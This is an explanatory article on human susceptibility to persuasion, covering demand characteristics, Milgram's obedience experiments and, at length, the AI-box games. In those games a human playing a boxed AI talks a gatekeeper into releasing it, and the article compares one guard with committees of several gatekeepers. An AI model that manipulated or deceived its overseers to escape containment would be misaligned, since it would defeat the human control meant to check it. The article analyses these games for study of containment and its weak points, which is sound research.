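# Human susceptibility to persuasion and social engineering, and whether laboratory results hold outside role-play

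## Persuasion, compliance and what an experiment can show

Human susceptibility to persuasion and social engineering is the extent to which people believe or do what someone else wants, even against their own interests or instructions. Psychologists measure it in laboratories, charities see it in their donations, and companies test it by sending their staff fake scam emails. The persuader may be a stranger, an impostor or, in much recent research, a conversational AI system.

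Compliance rates measured in one setting are hard to apply to another. In an AI-box game, one player acts as an AI locked inside a computer and tries to persuade another player to release it. In some of these games, players who had intended to refuse released it anyway. Whether a guard at a real laboratory would do the same depends on what those players believed, what they risked and why they had agreed to play.

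### Belief, action and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or wants by communicating with them. A woman whose neighbour convinces her that the town needs a bypass has been persuaded, even if she never acts on that belief. Compliance means doing what one is asked, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. A commuter who signs a petition just to get past the volunteer and catch his train has complied without being persuaded.

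Deceiving someone about the facts is different from changing their opinion. When a caller claims to be from the bank and asks a customer for a security code, she reads it out because she thinks she is talking to the bank. Her opinion about giving codes to strangers need not change. Social engineering means getting a person to give access, information or money by deceiving or pressing them. Phishing is social engineering through a message that falsely appears to come from a trusted sender.

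A rate for one of these outcomes cannot be used as an estimate of another, partly because researchers measure them in different units. An average shift of a few points on an opinion scale does not convert into a share of people who would hand over a password. The outcomes also have different causes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which people talked with an AI system and could then sign a real petition. In the first, the conversation made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign. Attitudes also changed, but the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Prompting the AI to supply information on the issue was relatively more effective at changing attitudes, but had no such advantage for behaviour. How much people learned was strongly associated with changes of opinion but not with signing.

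A persuader can still be good at both changing attitudes and getting people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI systems with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, in one study on attitudes and another on donations of real money. The AI did better in both studies. These results rank the two persuaders, but they don't provide a way to predict how much money a given change of opinion will bring in.

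### Role-play, deception and field studies

In a role-play study, participants knowingly act in an invented situation. The stakes of a study are what participants themselves, rather than their characters, gain or lose by complying, and in most role-play they are close to nil. Someone who plays a bank clerk and gives away the code to an imaginary vault loses nothing by it. The results therefore depend heavily on good faith, which is a participant's willingness to take the scenario seriously and answer within its premises when they could refuse automatically. A participant can defeat any persuader by typing "no" to every message. That refusal is evidence of stubbornness, but it is a poor test of whether the arguments would work on someone who listened to them.

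In a deception study, participants know they are in a study, but the researchers mislead them about what is happening in it. The best-known examples are Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what looked like electric shocks. Psychologists adopted deception because what people think about an experiment may affect how they behave in it, as the hypnosis researcher Martin Orne explained in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (1969). For participants, the stakes are whatever they believe them to be. But they also know they are in a laboratory with a responsible person in charge, and they may conclude that nobody would let anything terrible happen.

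Researchers therefore need to find out whether participants believed the story, but they have reasons not to look too hard. Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) describes a "pact of ignorance" in which the participant suspects that seeing through the cover story will make his answers useless, the experimenter does not want to throw them away, and so neither presses the point. One of Orne's subjects remarked that "Psychologists always lie!" In *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, Klein, Doyen and colleagues examined method sections from two psychology journals and found that they often left out whether anyone had probed the participants for suspicion, so readers cannot tell how many people thought the situation was real.

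A field experiment takes place in people's ordinary setting, usually without their knowing at the time that they are being tested. An employee who gets a fake phishing email from her own security department faces, as far as she knows, the same risks as with any other email. Her real loss is usually small, because the testers do not take her money. Field experiments come closest to the situations that matter, but the researcher learns less about each person. A click does not show whether the employee believed the message, was curious about it or hit the link by accident. Employees who know that their employer runs such tests may also be watching for one, so they may not behave as if unobserved. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* (McCambridge and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the research on this problem outside the laboratory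 and found few studies.

Participants' awareness of being in a study can vary separately from what they risk. Donors in the canvassing study, for example, knew they were taking part in research but gave real money.

### Demand characteristics

Orne's 1962 paper is the usual starting point for the worry that people behave differently because they are in an experiment. In a small demonstration, he asked casual acquaintances for a favour and, once they had agreed, asked them to do five push-ups. They were amazed and asked "Why?" People in a similar group, who had instead agreed to take part in a brief experiment, typically asked "Where?" when he made the same request.

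His group found the problem by accident while planning to compare a hypnotist's control over a hypnotised person with an experimenter's control over someone awake. They needed a task that people who were awake would refuse or soon abandon. They gave each subject about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on every sheet, took away his watch and told him that the experimenter would return eventually. Subjects were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

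The group then made the work plainly pointless. After each sheet, the subject had to pick up a card for further instructions. Every card told him to tear the sheet he had just finished into at least thirty-two pieces and start on the next. People kept at this for several hours too, with little sign of hostility. When asked afterwards, they said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. Orne and his colleagues, who did not consider tasks involving severe pain or exhaustion, failed to find one that subjects in an experiment would refuse.

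Orne's explanation was that volunteers agree in advance to do more or less what the experimenter asks, assuming it serves some purpose, and that they care how the study turns out. They want to be a "good subject", and many ask at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?" So they look for signs of what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly, mostly without being aware of it. Orne called these signs demand characteristics, "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". They include campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, a student who takes the same test before and after some treatment can guess that someone expects his score to change.

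The adding and tearing trials were informal, as Orne admitted, with three or four people in each group. A more careful experiment in the same paper concerns sensory deprivation studies, in which researchers cut people off from sights and sounds and record the effects. Orne and Karl Scheibe recreated the alarming set-up of such a study without the deprivation. Their subjects signed release forms and then sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water, a sandwich and a red panic button. The experimenters told ten other subjects that they were controls and had them sit in the same room for the same time without the button. The two groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures. Six of the differences passed a lenient 10% test of significance, and the combined result was very unlikely to be chance (p = .001). The alarming set-up alone produced some of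 the symptoms that other researchers had attributed to deprivation.

### How large the effect is

Orne's paper claims that people in an experiment will do nearly anything the experimenter tells them to, and also that they shift their answers towards the result they think the experimenter wants. Later research has mostly measured the shift in answers.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles, Wyatt and Frank, 2025) pooled 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately varied cues about the hypothesis, for instance by telling some participants what the researchers expected. On average, the cues moved responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (g = 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). An average participant who got the cue would therefore score at about the 58th percentile of those who did not.

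The spread of effects matters more than the average. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new and similar study should fall 95 times in 100, ran from −0.46 to 0.89. That range extends from people moving moderately away from what they think the researcher wants to moving strongly towards it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, Coles and colleagues' estimate of the spread would put roughly a quarter of them below zero.

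Most of those studies tested students in person, and the effects were smaller online. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, tested 2,252 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In one experiment, each participant divided a real dollar with a stranger. Some first read that the researchers expected them to give more than they normally would. In this group, 57% believed the hypothesis was that people would give large amounts, compared with 14% of those who had read nothing. The group that read the message gave 35 cents on average and the other group gave 32, a difference well within chance. In the other two experiments, a moral dilemma about animal research and a test of political attitudes, participants also understood what the researchers expected but did not act on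 it. Pooling all three, Woodley and colleagues concluded that any effect above 0.2 standard deviations was unlikely.

Their cues stated an expectation without pressuring participants. Earlier experiments, summarised by Woodley and colleagues, used the blunter wording "You will do us a favor if you do X", which moved behaviour by between 0.23 and 1.06 standard deviations. When another team used the same wording in other tasks, the effects were small and inconsistent. Because this wording makes a request, these experiments come closer to measuring compliance than experiments in which participants only guess the hypothesis.

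Researchers disagree about how much experimenter demand effects matter. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) argue in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that the evidence so far points to a limited impact, and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* takes the opposite view, arguing that the harmful cues are generally subtle ones that researchers do not notice, and that examples have turned up in many areas of psychology. Telling participants the hypothesis does not test the effect of such subtle cues, and Woodley and colleagues accept that subtler cues might work where theirs failed.

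The small estimates of the effect of hypothesis cues look sound for anonymous online studies of opinion, but they do not rule out the effect Orne illustrated with push-ups, that people may obey more once they have agreed to take part in a study. In nearly all of this research, both the people who get the cue and those who don't have agreed to take part, so any obedience this adds is the same in both groups and the comparison does not measure it. This may be a minor problem for persuasion studies that measure opinions. In studies that measure whether people do as they are told, the agreement to take part could account for much of the result, and a meta-analysis of hypothesis cues does not estimate how much.

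### Why role-play can mislead in both directions

Participants in a role-play study lose nothing real by complying, which makes compliance easier. A player may give in because he is curious about what happens next, because the other player's clever move seems to deserve a reward, or because refusing for an hour is dull. These motives would matter little to a clerk who could lose her job by complying.

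Role-play also makes it less risky to refuse. A receptionist who turns away a man claiming to be from head office risks a scene, and a reprimand if he turns out to be genuine. Someone playing the receptionist risks neither and can enjoy seeing through him. The player also knows that an attempt is coming, whereas a real receptionist is busy with other visitors and has no reason to think about impostors. Both differences would make people look harder to fool than they are.

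Studies of demand characteristics give some support to this second kind of error. Orne thought that when the cues become too obvious, participants notice what the experimenter expects and try so hard to be honest that they can push the results the other way. Woodley and colleagues cite an experiment by Seetahul and Greitemeyer in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they believed the researchers wanted to link such games to aggression. People who think a study is about gullibility have a similar reason to act more resistant than they are.

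Researchers therefore can't correct a role-play rate by adding or subtracting a standard amount, because the direction of the error depends on which role the player finds more attractive. That varies with the scenario and the sort of person who volunteers.

### Five questions for every case

1. Did the participants think it was real? In a deception study or a field experiment this needs evidence, preferably from open questions put to people afterwards by someone who does not mind hearing that they saw through it.

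2. What did they stand to lose, both by complying and by refusing? A real dollar is a stake, though a small one beside a job or a year's savings.

3. Could they leave, or consult someone else? Orne's adders sat without a watch, waiting for an experimenter who would return "eventually". A customer who gets a strange call from her bank can hang up and ring the branch, unless the caller manages to keep her on the line.

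4. How were they selected? Woodley and colleagues admitted only people who had completed more than 500 tasks on Prolific with an approval rating above 99%, while Orne drew largely on students who believed in the value of science. People who volunteer to resist a persuader are a narrower group still.

5. What counted as success? Opening a phishing email, clicking on its link and typing in a password are different outcomes with different rates, and a persuader who needs one person in a thousand to give in can do very well against a population that nearly always refuses.

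## The AI-box games

By 2002, people who expected AI to overtake human intelligence were discussing the precaution of running such a system on a sealed computer whose only outside link was a text channel to its programmers. The developers would release it once it had convinced them that it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought this would fail because the system would talk someone into letting it out. The usual reply was that a person who has made up her mind can always say no. Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing the AI himself in a private chat.

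Yudkowsky claimed that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than any human, could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. No game between two people can test that. His opponents said they could not imagine anything even such an AI could say that would change their minds. If a mere human can change their minds, then what they can imagine is a poor guide to what would happen. In July 2002, he told a mailing list that the point of the game was to show these people that they were wrong.

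One genuine win is enough for that purpose, but it does not show how often people give in. Much of the later dispute about the games comes from treating them as measurements of that rate.

### The protocol

Yudkowsky wrote the full rules only after he had played twice. For those two games the players had agreed on nothing except secrecy and a minimum of two hours. He says that he followed the later restrictions on the AI player voluntarily, and that he wished he had thought of the rules for the gatekeeper sooner. (In what follows the gatekeeper is "she" and the AI player "he", to keep them apart.)

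**Time.** The gatekeeper must talk to the AI for at least the agreed period. She may not turn away from the screen and listen to music, or end the game early by declaring that she will destroy the hardware at the first plea for freedom. The game may continue past the agreed period if she is willing to keep listening. The second game in 2002, which Yudkowsky won, lasted around four hours by his account. This rule favours the AI player because the gatekeeper cannot leave early.

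The AI player may promise anything within the story, but he may not offer or threaten anything outside it. He can't, for example, pay the gatekeeper $100 to lose or send someone to frighten her. The only real money is a "handicap" that he pays her if she keeps the box shut. These rules favour the gatekeeper, since they prevent bribes and give her a small reward for refusing.

**Voluntary release.** The gatekeeper loses only if she knowingly decides to let the AI out. Tricking her into typing "You are out" in reply to something else does not count, nor does a lapse that a real AI could exploit, such as accepting the blueprint for a tiny factory or granting a limited internet connection. This rule also favours the gatekeeper, and it excludes much of social engineering, because a real impostor can succeed through the target's mistake.

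The gatekeeper must "remain engaged" and may not make demands that nobody could simulate. If she asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say he has provided one, and both continue as though it works. If she wants a week to think, he can announce that the week has passed. But she may resist by any means, including "simple refusal to be convinced" and dropping out of character, as long as she keeps talking. Readers of *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay on who should guard a dangerous AI, disagreed about what this means. One argued that a gatekeeper who types "no" to every message is not engaged in any natural sense of the word, and that the rules therefore contradict themselves.

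If blind refusal is allowed, the gatekeeper can always win. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says the players are trying to settle a disagreement, not to play a fair game. The protocol lets the gatekeeper decide how much she should engage, but if she feels she ought to listen and reply, she gives up her best defence.

**Facts.** The AI player supplies the results of every test the gatekeeper runs. He decides what she sees when she inspects the AI's source code, and he can invent the project's history. She can't declare that the AI's cancer cure killed all the patients, but she can say she doesn't care how the AI was built. As one reader of the *Lord of the Rings* essay pointed out, he can also tell her that nobody will arrest her for opening the box, and she has to play as though this were true.

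Under the rules, the gatekeeper has both the power and the right to open the box on her own. She may not consult real friends during the game or make the AI persuade an imaginary committee. This favours the AI player, who has only one person to convince.

The AI player may lie and manipulate without any of the usual ethical limits on persuasion. Even when the player seems to step outside the game to give an honest assurance, that may be another tactic. However, the gatekeeper has the final say on what the rules mean, and the AI wins only if she announces its release.

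The players may reveal only the outcome of a game unless both agree to reveal more. Yudkowsky said in 2002 that he did not want people to read a transcript and decide that they would never have fallen for it. The rule also lets the AI player use the same approach on his next opponent. It spares the gatekeeper some embarrassment, which may make it easier for her to give in.

### The record

In March 2002 Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell with a handicap of $10, and in July he played David McFadzean with a handicap of $20. Both men let him out. At the time, his stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing to contain transhuman AI and who said they could not imagine how even such an AI would persuade them to let it out. He described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

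Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, told the mailing list that he would never have believed such gatekeepers could change their minds in two hours. They had said they were firm, but he wondered how committed they had been, what they thought would happen if they opened the box, and why they wanted to keep it shut. He suggested that others publicly question the next gatekeeper beforehand and give her reasons to refuse, so that everyone could see how firmly she held her view. Yudkowsky liked the idea and later recommended it on his page.

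Yudkowsky played three more games that he never added to that page. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he recalls that people began offering him thousands of dollars, such as $5,000, if he could convince them to let him out. They seemed to him more curious than sincerely convinced that no AI could do it, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, then won the first game and lost the next two. He stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

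Justin Corwin, another early player of the AI, ran 26 games. *AI boxing*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, notes that Yudkowsky's subjects came to him and played under a time limit, whereas Corwin approached his own and set no limit. People who did not ask to play are less likely to have a theory to defend or a taste for this sort of contest, so Corwin's results could have been more informative. But the entry says only that gatekeepers let each man out on "many - but not all" occasions, which is too vague to give a rate.

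*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* (Datawitch, 2024) gives a fuller account of a more recent loss, written by the loser. Datawitch, a software engineer, played against a housemate called Ra, having at first dismissed the proposal in the belief that losing was impossible. The two played by text from separate rooms, with no money at stake. They did not register the game publicly in advance, although Datawitch told a few friends about it. After about four hours, Datawitch typed the words that released the AI, exhausted and barely able to believe it. Unlike the gatekeepers of 2002, Datawitch had always been certain that a real superintelligence could get out, but had expected to hold out against a human.

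### Small numbers and large stakes

Yudkowsky won three games out of five, or 60%, but five games are too few to pin down his true chance of winning, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. If his true chance were 15%, he would win three or more games out of five only about one time in forty, and if it were 95%, he would win three or fewer about as rarely. Even this wide range relies on the false assumption that the five opponents were alike.

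The record can still rule out very low success rates. If Yudkowsky had only a 1% chance against each of these players, he would win three or more of five games about once in 100,000 series. If everyone reported the outcomes truthfully, people of this kind gave in to him well over 1% of the time.

Yudkowsky won both of the 2002 games, which had $10 or $20 at stake, but only one of the three with thousands at stake. This is weak evidence that larger stakes make people harder to persuade. If the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, he would have won both 2002 games 30% of the time (in three of the ten possible arrangements).

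More than the money changed between the 2002 games and the later ones. Gatekeepers in 2002 had publicly committed to a view about boxing, and if they gave in, they only lost the chance to receive a small payment. The later gatekeepers had mostly come out of curiosity and had to pay if they gave in. Yudkowsky was also now playing for a prize. Any of these differences might have affected the results.

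Carl Shulman, the gatekeeper who let Yudkowsky out in the first of the expensive games, later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the stakes because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status, and that winning the first game had made Yudkowsky overconfident about the next two.

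Shulman's statement suggests a different grouping. If his game belongs with those of 2002, Yudkowsky won all three games in which the gatekeeper did not care about the money and lost both games in which the gatekeeper did. Three wins can fall among five games in ten ways, and only one fits this pattern, so chance would produce it 10% of the time. No grouping of five games with three wins could give a lower figure, so even a perfect pattern would prove little. This pattern is also suspect because the games were grouped after the results were known. The grouping relies on Shulman's later account of his state of mind and assumes that about $5,000 mattered to the two gatekeepers who won.

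Betting real money on the outcome also distorts the game. Suppose the gatekeeper, thinking as her character would, comes to believe that opening the box would be best for the world. Her character would then have no reason to keep it shut, but the player still would, because she would lose $5,000 by opening it. Some people conclude that a game without money is the most realistic kind, provided the player can imagine herself into the part.

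That proviso is hard to meet, because a real guard would have strong reasons to refuse, such as fear of a catastrophe or of prison, and perhaps strong reasons to agree, if she thought the AI could cure someone she loved. A $10 game provides neither, and a $5,000 game provides only a reason to refuse. If Shulman is right, the two losses suggest that a motive the persuader can't talk away is a good defence. Real guards could have such motives too, but the games can't show how strong those motives would need to be.

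The same difficulty affects the challenges that readers posted under Datawitch's account. One reader offered to play gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, putting up at least $10,000 against $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. Another offered similar terms. An AI player who thought he had a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning would expect to profit. But risking $10,000 would give the gatekeeper the sort of outside motive that Shulman thought decisive, so her victory would be weak evidence of how a gatekeeper with no money at stake would do.

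### The case for a general vulnerability

Russell and McFadzean had said that they could not imagine being persuaded, and Datawitch had thought that losing was impossible. All three gave in within hours to a person typing to them. Yudkowsky's explanation is that when people can't think of an argument that would persuade them, they just haven't found one yet. Later evidence that people misjudge their own compliance gives this some support. The games were meant to test this kind of confidence, which supporters of boxing were relying on for protection.

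Datawitch points out that the game is in some ways easier for the gatekeeper than guarding a real AI would be. The gatekeeper has to hold out for a couple of hours, while a real guard would do it as a full-time job. The AI in the game can get out only if the gatekeeper agrees, whereas a real one might find a technical way to copy itself elsewhere. The AI player is also only human. Datawitch considers any win under these handicaps at least weak evidence of the danger, but admits that the handicaps may not balance the game's lower stakes. That seems fair. More hours and a more skilled persuader would presumably raise the AI's win rate, and a real guard's fear of the consequences would lower it. Nobody has measured either effect in these games.

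Another argument is that even a low success rate matters. If an AI has a 1% chance of talking a guard into opening every lock she controls, even perfect locks can't make the box more than 99% secure in that encounter, and the risk grows with the number of guards and attempts. The reasoning is sound, but it takes the conditions of the encounter as given. Designers can reduce how often anyone has such a conversation, give the AI less reason to try to escape, or make sure that the person who talks to it can't open the box.

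Some of those who discussed the 2024 game thought the scenario was out of date, because companies had connected their AI systems to the internet within months of launching them. One replied that somebody at each company still reads what a new model writes and decides whether it may have contact with the public. He thought many of these employees would say, as the gatekeepers had, that nobody could persuade them to approve an unsafe model. The comparison works for the overconfidence but less well for the setting, since a company can have several people review the same model and can discipline someone who approves it carelessly.

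### Reasons to let the AI win

Datawitch gave in knowing that this would not release a dangerous machine. A reader asked how the result could then be evidence about someone who believed she was about to release one. This objection is hard to answer if the games are used to estimate how often people would release a dangerous machine, since curiosity or boredom is reason enough to give in when nothing is at stake.

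Good faith makes this problem worse. A player who has agreed to help settle a question may feel obliged to weigh what the AI player says, even when her character would have stopped listening long before. Orne's volunteers seem to have felt a similar obligation to the experimenter. But this does not easily explain Datawitch's loss, because Datawitch knew that the rules permitted stubborn refusal, had planned to rely on it if necessary, and reports playing to win.

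Other players may have wanted to lose. A gatekeeper who thinks the world is too relaxed about AI could see a reported escape as useful publicity, and several commenters suspected this of the people who let the AI out. Such a gatekeeper could lose by not trying very hard, without any bribe or conspiracy. *AI in a box*, a forum discussion from 2011, suggests that by looking for people who insisted they would never open the box, Yudkowsky may have been choosing people already sympathetic to him or his argument.

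His policy of playing advocates of boxing partly offsets this, because those players had publicly taken the opposite side. But they had to take the idea of transhuman AI seriously to qualify. Someone who found the idea silly would have been less likely to volunteer and perhaps much harder to persuade. The players came from a small circle of people who enjoyed arguing about the future of AI, and many probably admired someone who could change their minds.

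### Secrecy and unreported games

LessWrong's newer entry, *AI Boxing*, notes that the text of Yudkowsky's games has never become public. Outsiders can't tell whether his opponents found a good argument, misunderstood the rules or got bored. The sceptical post *About the AI Box Experiment* concludes that a win shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they let the AI out. That is true of the public evidence, since outsiders see only the message.

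The players could simply have agreed to report a win. A reader of Datawitch's post observed that a gatekeeper might accept a smaller bribe for saying she had opened an imaginary box than for opening a real one. In a thread called *The AI Box Experiment* on a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a poster who said he was a scientist doubted that the games had taken place as described. Another poster, who knew some of the people involved, vouched for their sincerity but wanted someone to repeat the experiment properly and publish the results.

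The two losses are evidence against collusion. Someone who could arrange his wins would have had little reason to lose two more games played for thousands of dollars, or to make the losses public. But the losses do not show that the other gatekeepers tried their best, because a gatekeeper can want to lose without telling her opponent.

One defence of secrecy is that players may behave differently if they expect the transcript to be published. Datawitch had said things during the game that were too personal to post, and thought that the conversation would have gone differently if both players had expected an audience. Another reader agreed, and pointed out that a gatekeeper who knows that the transcript will appear online has a large incentive to hold out, to avoid becoming known as the sucker who opened the box. Publication would therefore add an outside motive, much as a bet does. Yudkowsky's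 reason, that secrecy stops people from assuring themselves that the method would not work on them, is less convincing because secrecy also stops them from finding out whether they are right.

One commenter proposed a compromise in which a trusted third party reads the log and answers a few questions, such as whether the AI player offered a real bribe or the gatekeeper conceded in order to publicize AI safety. This would address most suspicions of cheating without exposing anyone. Some players have made their logs available, including two other people whose game is listed on LessWrong Wiki.

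Unreported games are a separate problem. A gatekeeper who says no for two hours has done what everyone expected and may not think the game worth writing about. In the comments on Datawitch's post, one reader who had won as gatekeeper asked whether such "predictable" victories go unreported. Another remembered winning easily against a friend in about 2015. Losing AI players do sometimes publish accounts, such as *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, but nobody keeps a full list of games.

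Selective reporting could make the AI's win rate look much higher than it is. Suppose that people play 60 games and the AI wins three, or 5%. If the players write up every AI win but only one in ten of the gatekeepers' wins, readers will find three AI wins and about six losses, and will think that the AI wins a third of the time. The *Lord of the Rings* essay's estimate that the AI seems to win about half of these games can only cover the games that people chose to report. This bias does not affect Yudkowsky's own five games if, as his account implies, they are all the games he played.

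### The prison guards

Prisoners have long tried to talk their way past guards, and guards seldom release them because of a good argument. The *Lord of the Rings* essay expresses doubt that Yudkowsky, if he were locked up, could persuade a prison guard to let him go within a few hours. Yet he wins about half of his AI-box games. The essay suggests this is because the guards are played by AI researchers, who spend their time on strange scenarios and are unusually willing to change their minds when they hear a good argument. Guarding a dangerous AI would require someone with a simple sense of duty or training in resisting persuasion, such as a real prison guard or a spy.

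In reply, one reader noted that the incentives are different. A guard who lets a prisoner walk out will almost certainly be blamed, and most prisoners have little to offer in return for that risk. Escaped prisoners would also have to spend the rest of their lives in hiding, which makes escape less attractive to those who do have something to offer. An AI that could make its guard rich or cure her illness would be in a better position to bargain. Another reader answered that the person guarding a real AI might also face arrest and public disgrace, which the game leaves out. Both are good reasons not to use the result of a game to predict what a real guard would do.

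The earlier discussion on the Eclipse Phase forum offers an explanation that does not depend on the guard's character. The poster Arenamontanus, passing on a colleague's comparison with real prisoners, argued that a jail is a system, which can be much harder to convince than one person because it checks decisions and punishes disloyal staff. Byzantine Laser, who had started the thread, added that a guard who wants to help a prisoner must still get him past someone at the front door, and knowing this makes the guard less likely to try. A third poster noted that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time without holding the keys to their cells.

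This seems the best explanation of the contrast, but it rests on general knowledge of prisons, and nobody in either discussion counted how often prisoners try to argue their way out. The AI-box protocol removes nearly everything that protects a prison. Only one person can open the door, she may not ask for advice, and the persuader may declare that she will not be punished. The games would be a reasonable warning to an organisation that left one employee alone with a dangerous AI on those terms, but they are much weaker evidence about a guard with colleagues and a supervisor.

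Players could test how much those safeguards help. Byzantine Laser expected the AI to win far less often against several researchers at once, especially three or more. Yudkowsky's 2002 page already lists such variants, including a committee that must agree unanimously and a gatekeeper who can physically open the box but has no right to. He had no time to run them himself. Anders Sandberg (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, proposed a role-playing scenario with an audience or a committee of gatekeepers, which would give the players stronger reasons to keep the AI in. He thought of trying it on his gaming group but worried that they might be too easy to persuade, since at their last session they had accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation.

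## Milgram's obedience experiments and what the participants believed

In his obedience experiments of the early 1960s, Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, measured how long volunteers would go on giving shocks because an experimenter told them to. He needed the volunteers to believe that the danger was real, whereas everyone who plays gatekeeper in an AI-box game knows that nothing in the box is dangerous. In the best-known versions of the experiment, about two thirds of the volunteers went on to the last switch.

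Milgram's results are the standard evidence that ordinary people will obey an authority who tells them to hurt someone. The results support that conclusion only if the volunteers believed that someone was in pain, and psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether they did.

### The procedure

Each volunteer met a second man who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. The experimenter told them that he was studying how punishment affects memory. The two men drew lots for the roles of teacher and learner, but Milgram had rigged the draw so that the real volunteer always became the teacher. The volunteer watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair and received a sample shock of 45 volts.

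The shock generator had 30 switches, rising in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. Their labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The teacher tested the learner's memory for word pairs and pressed the next switch up after every mistake. The learner received no shocks, and his mistakes and protests were scripted.

In the version with spoken protests, the learner began to grunt at 75 volts. He demanded to leave at 150, and at 180 he cried out that he could no longer stand the pain. At 300 volts he refused to answer any more questions, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter gave up to four fixed prompts in order, known as prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended. The experimenter told teachers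 who worried about injury that the shocks might be painful but would do no permanent damage.

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported on 40 men who could not see the learner and heard him only when he banged on the wall at high voltages. Of these, 26 pressed every switch (65%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 79%), and the other 14 stopped early.

### What changed the rate

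Bringing the learner closer reduced obedience. It fell to 62.5% when the teacher could hear the learner's voice through the wall, to 40% when the two sat in the same room, and to 30% when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand in place for the shock.

Moving the experimenter away had a larger effect. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram describes a version in which the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. About a fifth of the participants continued to the highest voltage. Some of the others told the experimenter that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch.

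In another version, Milgram seated two actors beside the participant as fellow teachers, and both refused to go on. Only four of 40 participants then continued to 450 volts. This gives some support to the guess, in discussions of the AI-box games, that several gatekeepers would resist better than one. But Milgram's participants saw others refuse first, which might not happen in a committee of gatekeepers.

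Across all the variations of the experiment, the share of participants who went to the highest voltage ranged from 0 to 93%, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. In 21 of the variations combined, 43.6% of 740 participants did so. The famous 65% therefore comes from one arrangement of people in rooms, and quite small changes to that arrangement could halve it.

One explanation for these differences is that many people found it too awkward to defy the experimenter in person. Grzyb and Doliński (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite a comparison by Künstler. An average of 54.61% of participants completed the series of shocks in conditions where they had to start a confrontation to stop, compared with 11.25% where they could stop without one. The conditions differed in other ways too, so awkwardness may not account for the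 whole gap.

### Orne and Holland's objection

Orne, who had introduced the idea of demand characteristics, and his colleague Charles Holland argued in *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions* (1968) that Milgram's participants had good reason to doubt the learner was being hurt. The experimenter says he is interested in the learner's memory, yet the experimenter could easily do everything he asks of the teacher, so a teacher might guess that he is the real subject. When the learner screams to be let out, the experimenter calmly goes on taking notes. Orne and Holland argued that most people regard scientists as reasonable, and would sooner conclude that the learner was unhurt than that the experimenter was a fanatic.

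They compared the teacher to an audience member who helps a stage magician with a guillotine. The magician has just cut a cabbage in half with it, and another volunteer is lying under the blade. The helper may laugh nervously, but he releases the lever because he knows that no one will be hurt.

This would also explain why obedience fell as the learner came closer. A bang on the wall does little to outweigh the experimenter's calm, but a good actor in the same room is more convincing. Milgram himself thought that people find it harder to ignore a victim who is near them. Both explanations predict the fall in obedience, so we can't tell from the rates which is right. Obedience was also lower when Milgram ran the experiment from a rented office in Bridgeport with no apparent link to Yale, and that result is ambiguous in the same way. Participants may have felt less respect for the authority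 or less confidence that it would keep the learner safe.

Orne had already found that people would trust an experimenter even when a task looked dangerous. He and Frederick Evans told six people under hypnosis to throw fuming nitric acid at a research assistant. Five of them did, as did all six people in a group who were only pretending to be hypnotised. The experimenters also had little trouble getting people to pick up a venomous snake or take a coin out of the acid with their bare fingers. The participants later said they had been sure that someone had taken precautions. Orne's colleagues, who were not taking part in an experiment, refused to try any of these tasks.

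Holland repeated Milgram's procedure for his doctorate in 1967. When he questioned the participants carefully afterwards, three quarters of those in the standard version said that they had not really believed the setup. He had told a second group beforehand that something about the experiment would be "fishy", and a third that the real shocks were a tenth of the marked strength. Both groups obeyed about as often as the standard group and seemed just as upset. A second experimenter, who did not know what each participant had been told, could not tell the groups apart.

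The similar rates in Holland's experiment are only weak evidence that belief doesn't affect behavior. If most of the standard group had already seen through the deception, the warnings would have changed few minds, and the groups would have behaved alike whether or not belief matters. But the experiment shows that someone can look distressed without believing that the learner is suffering.

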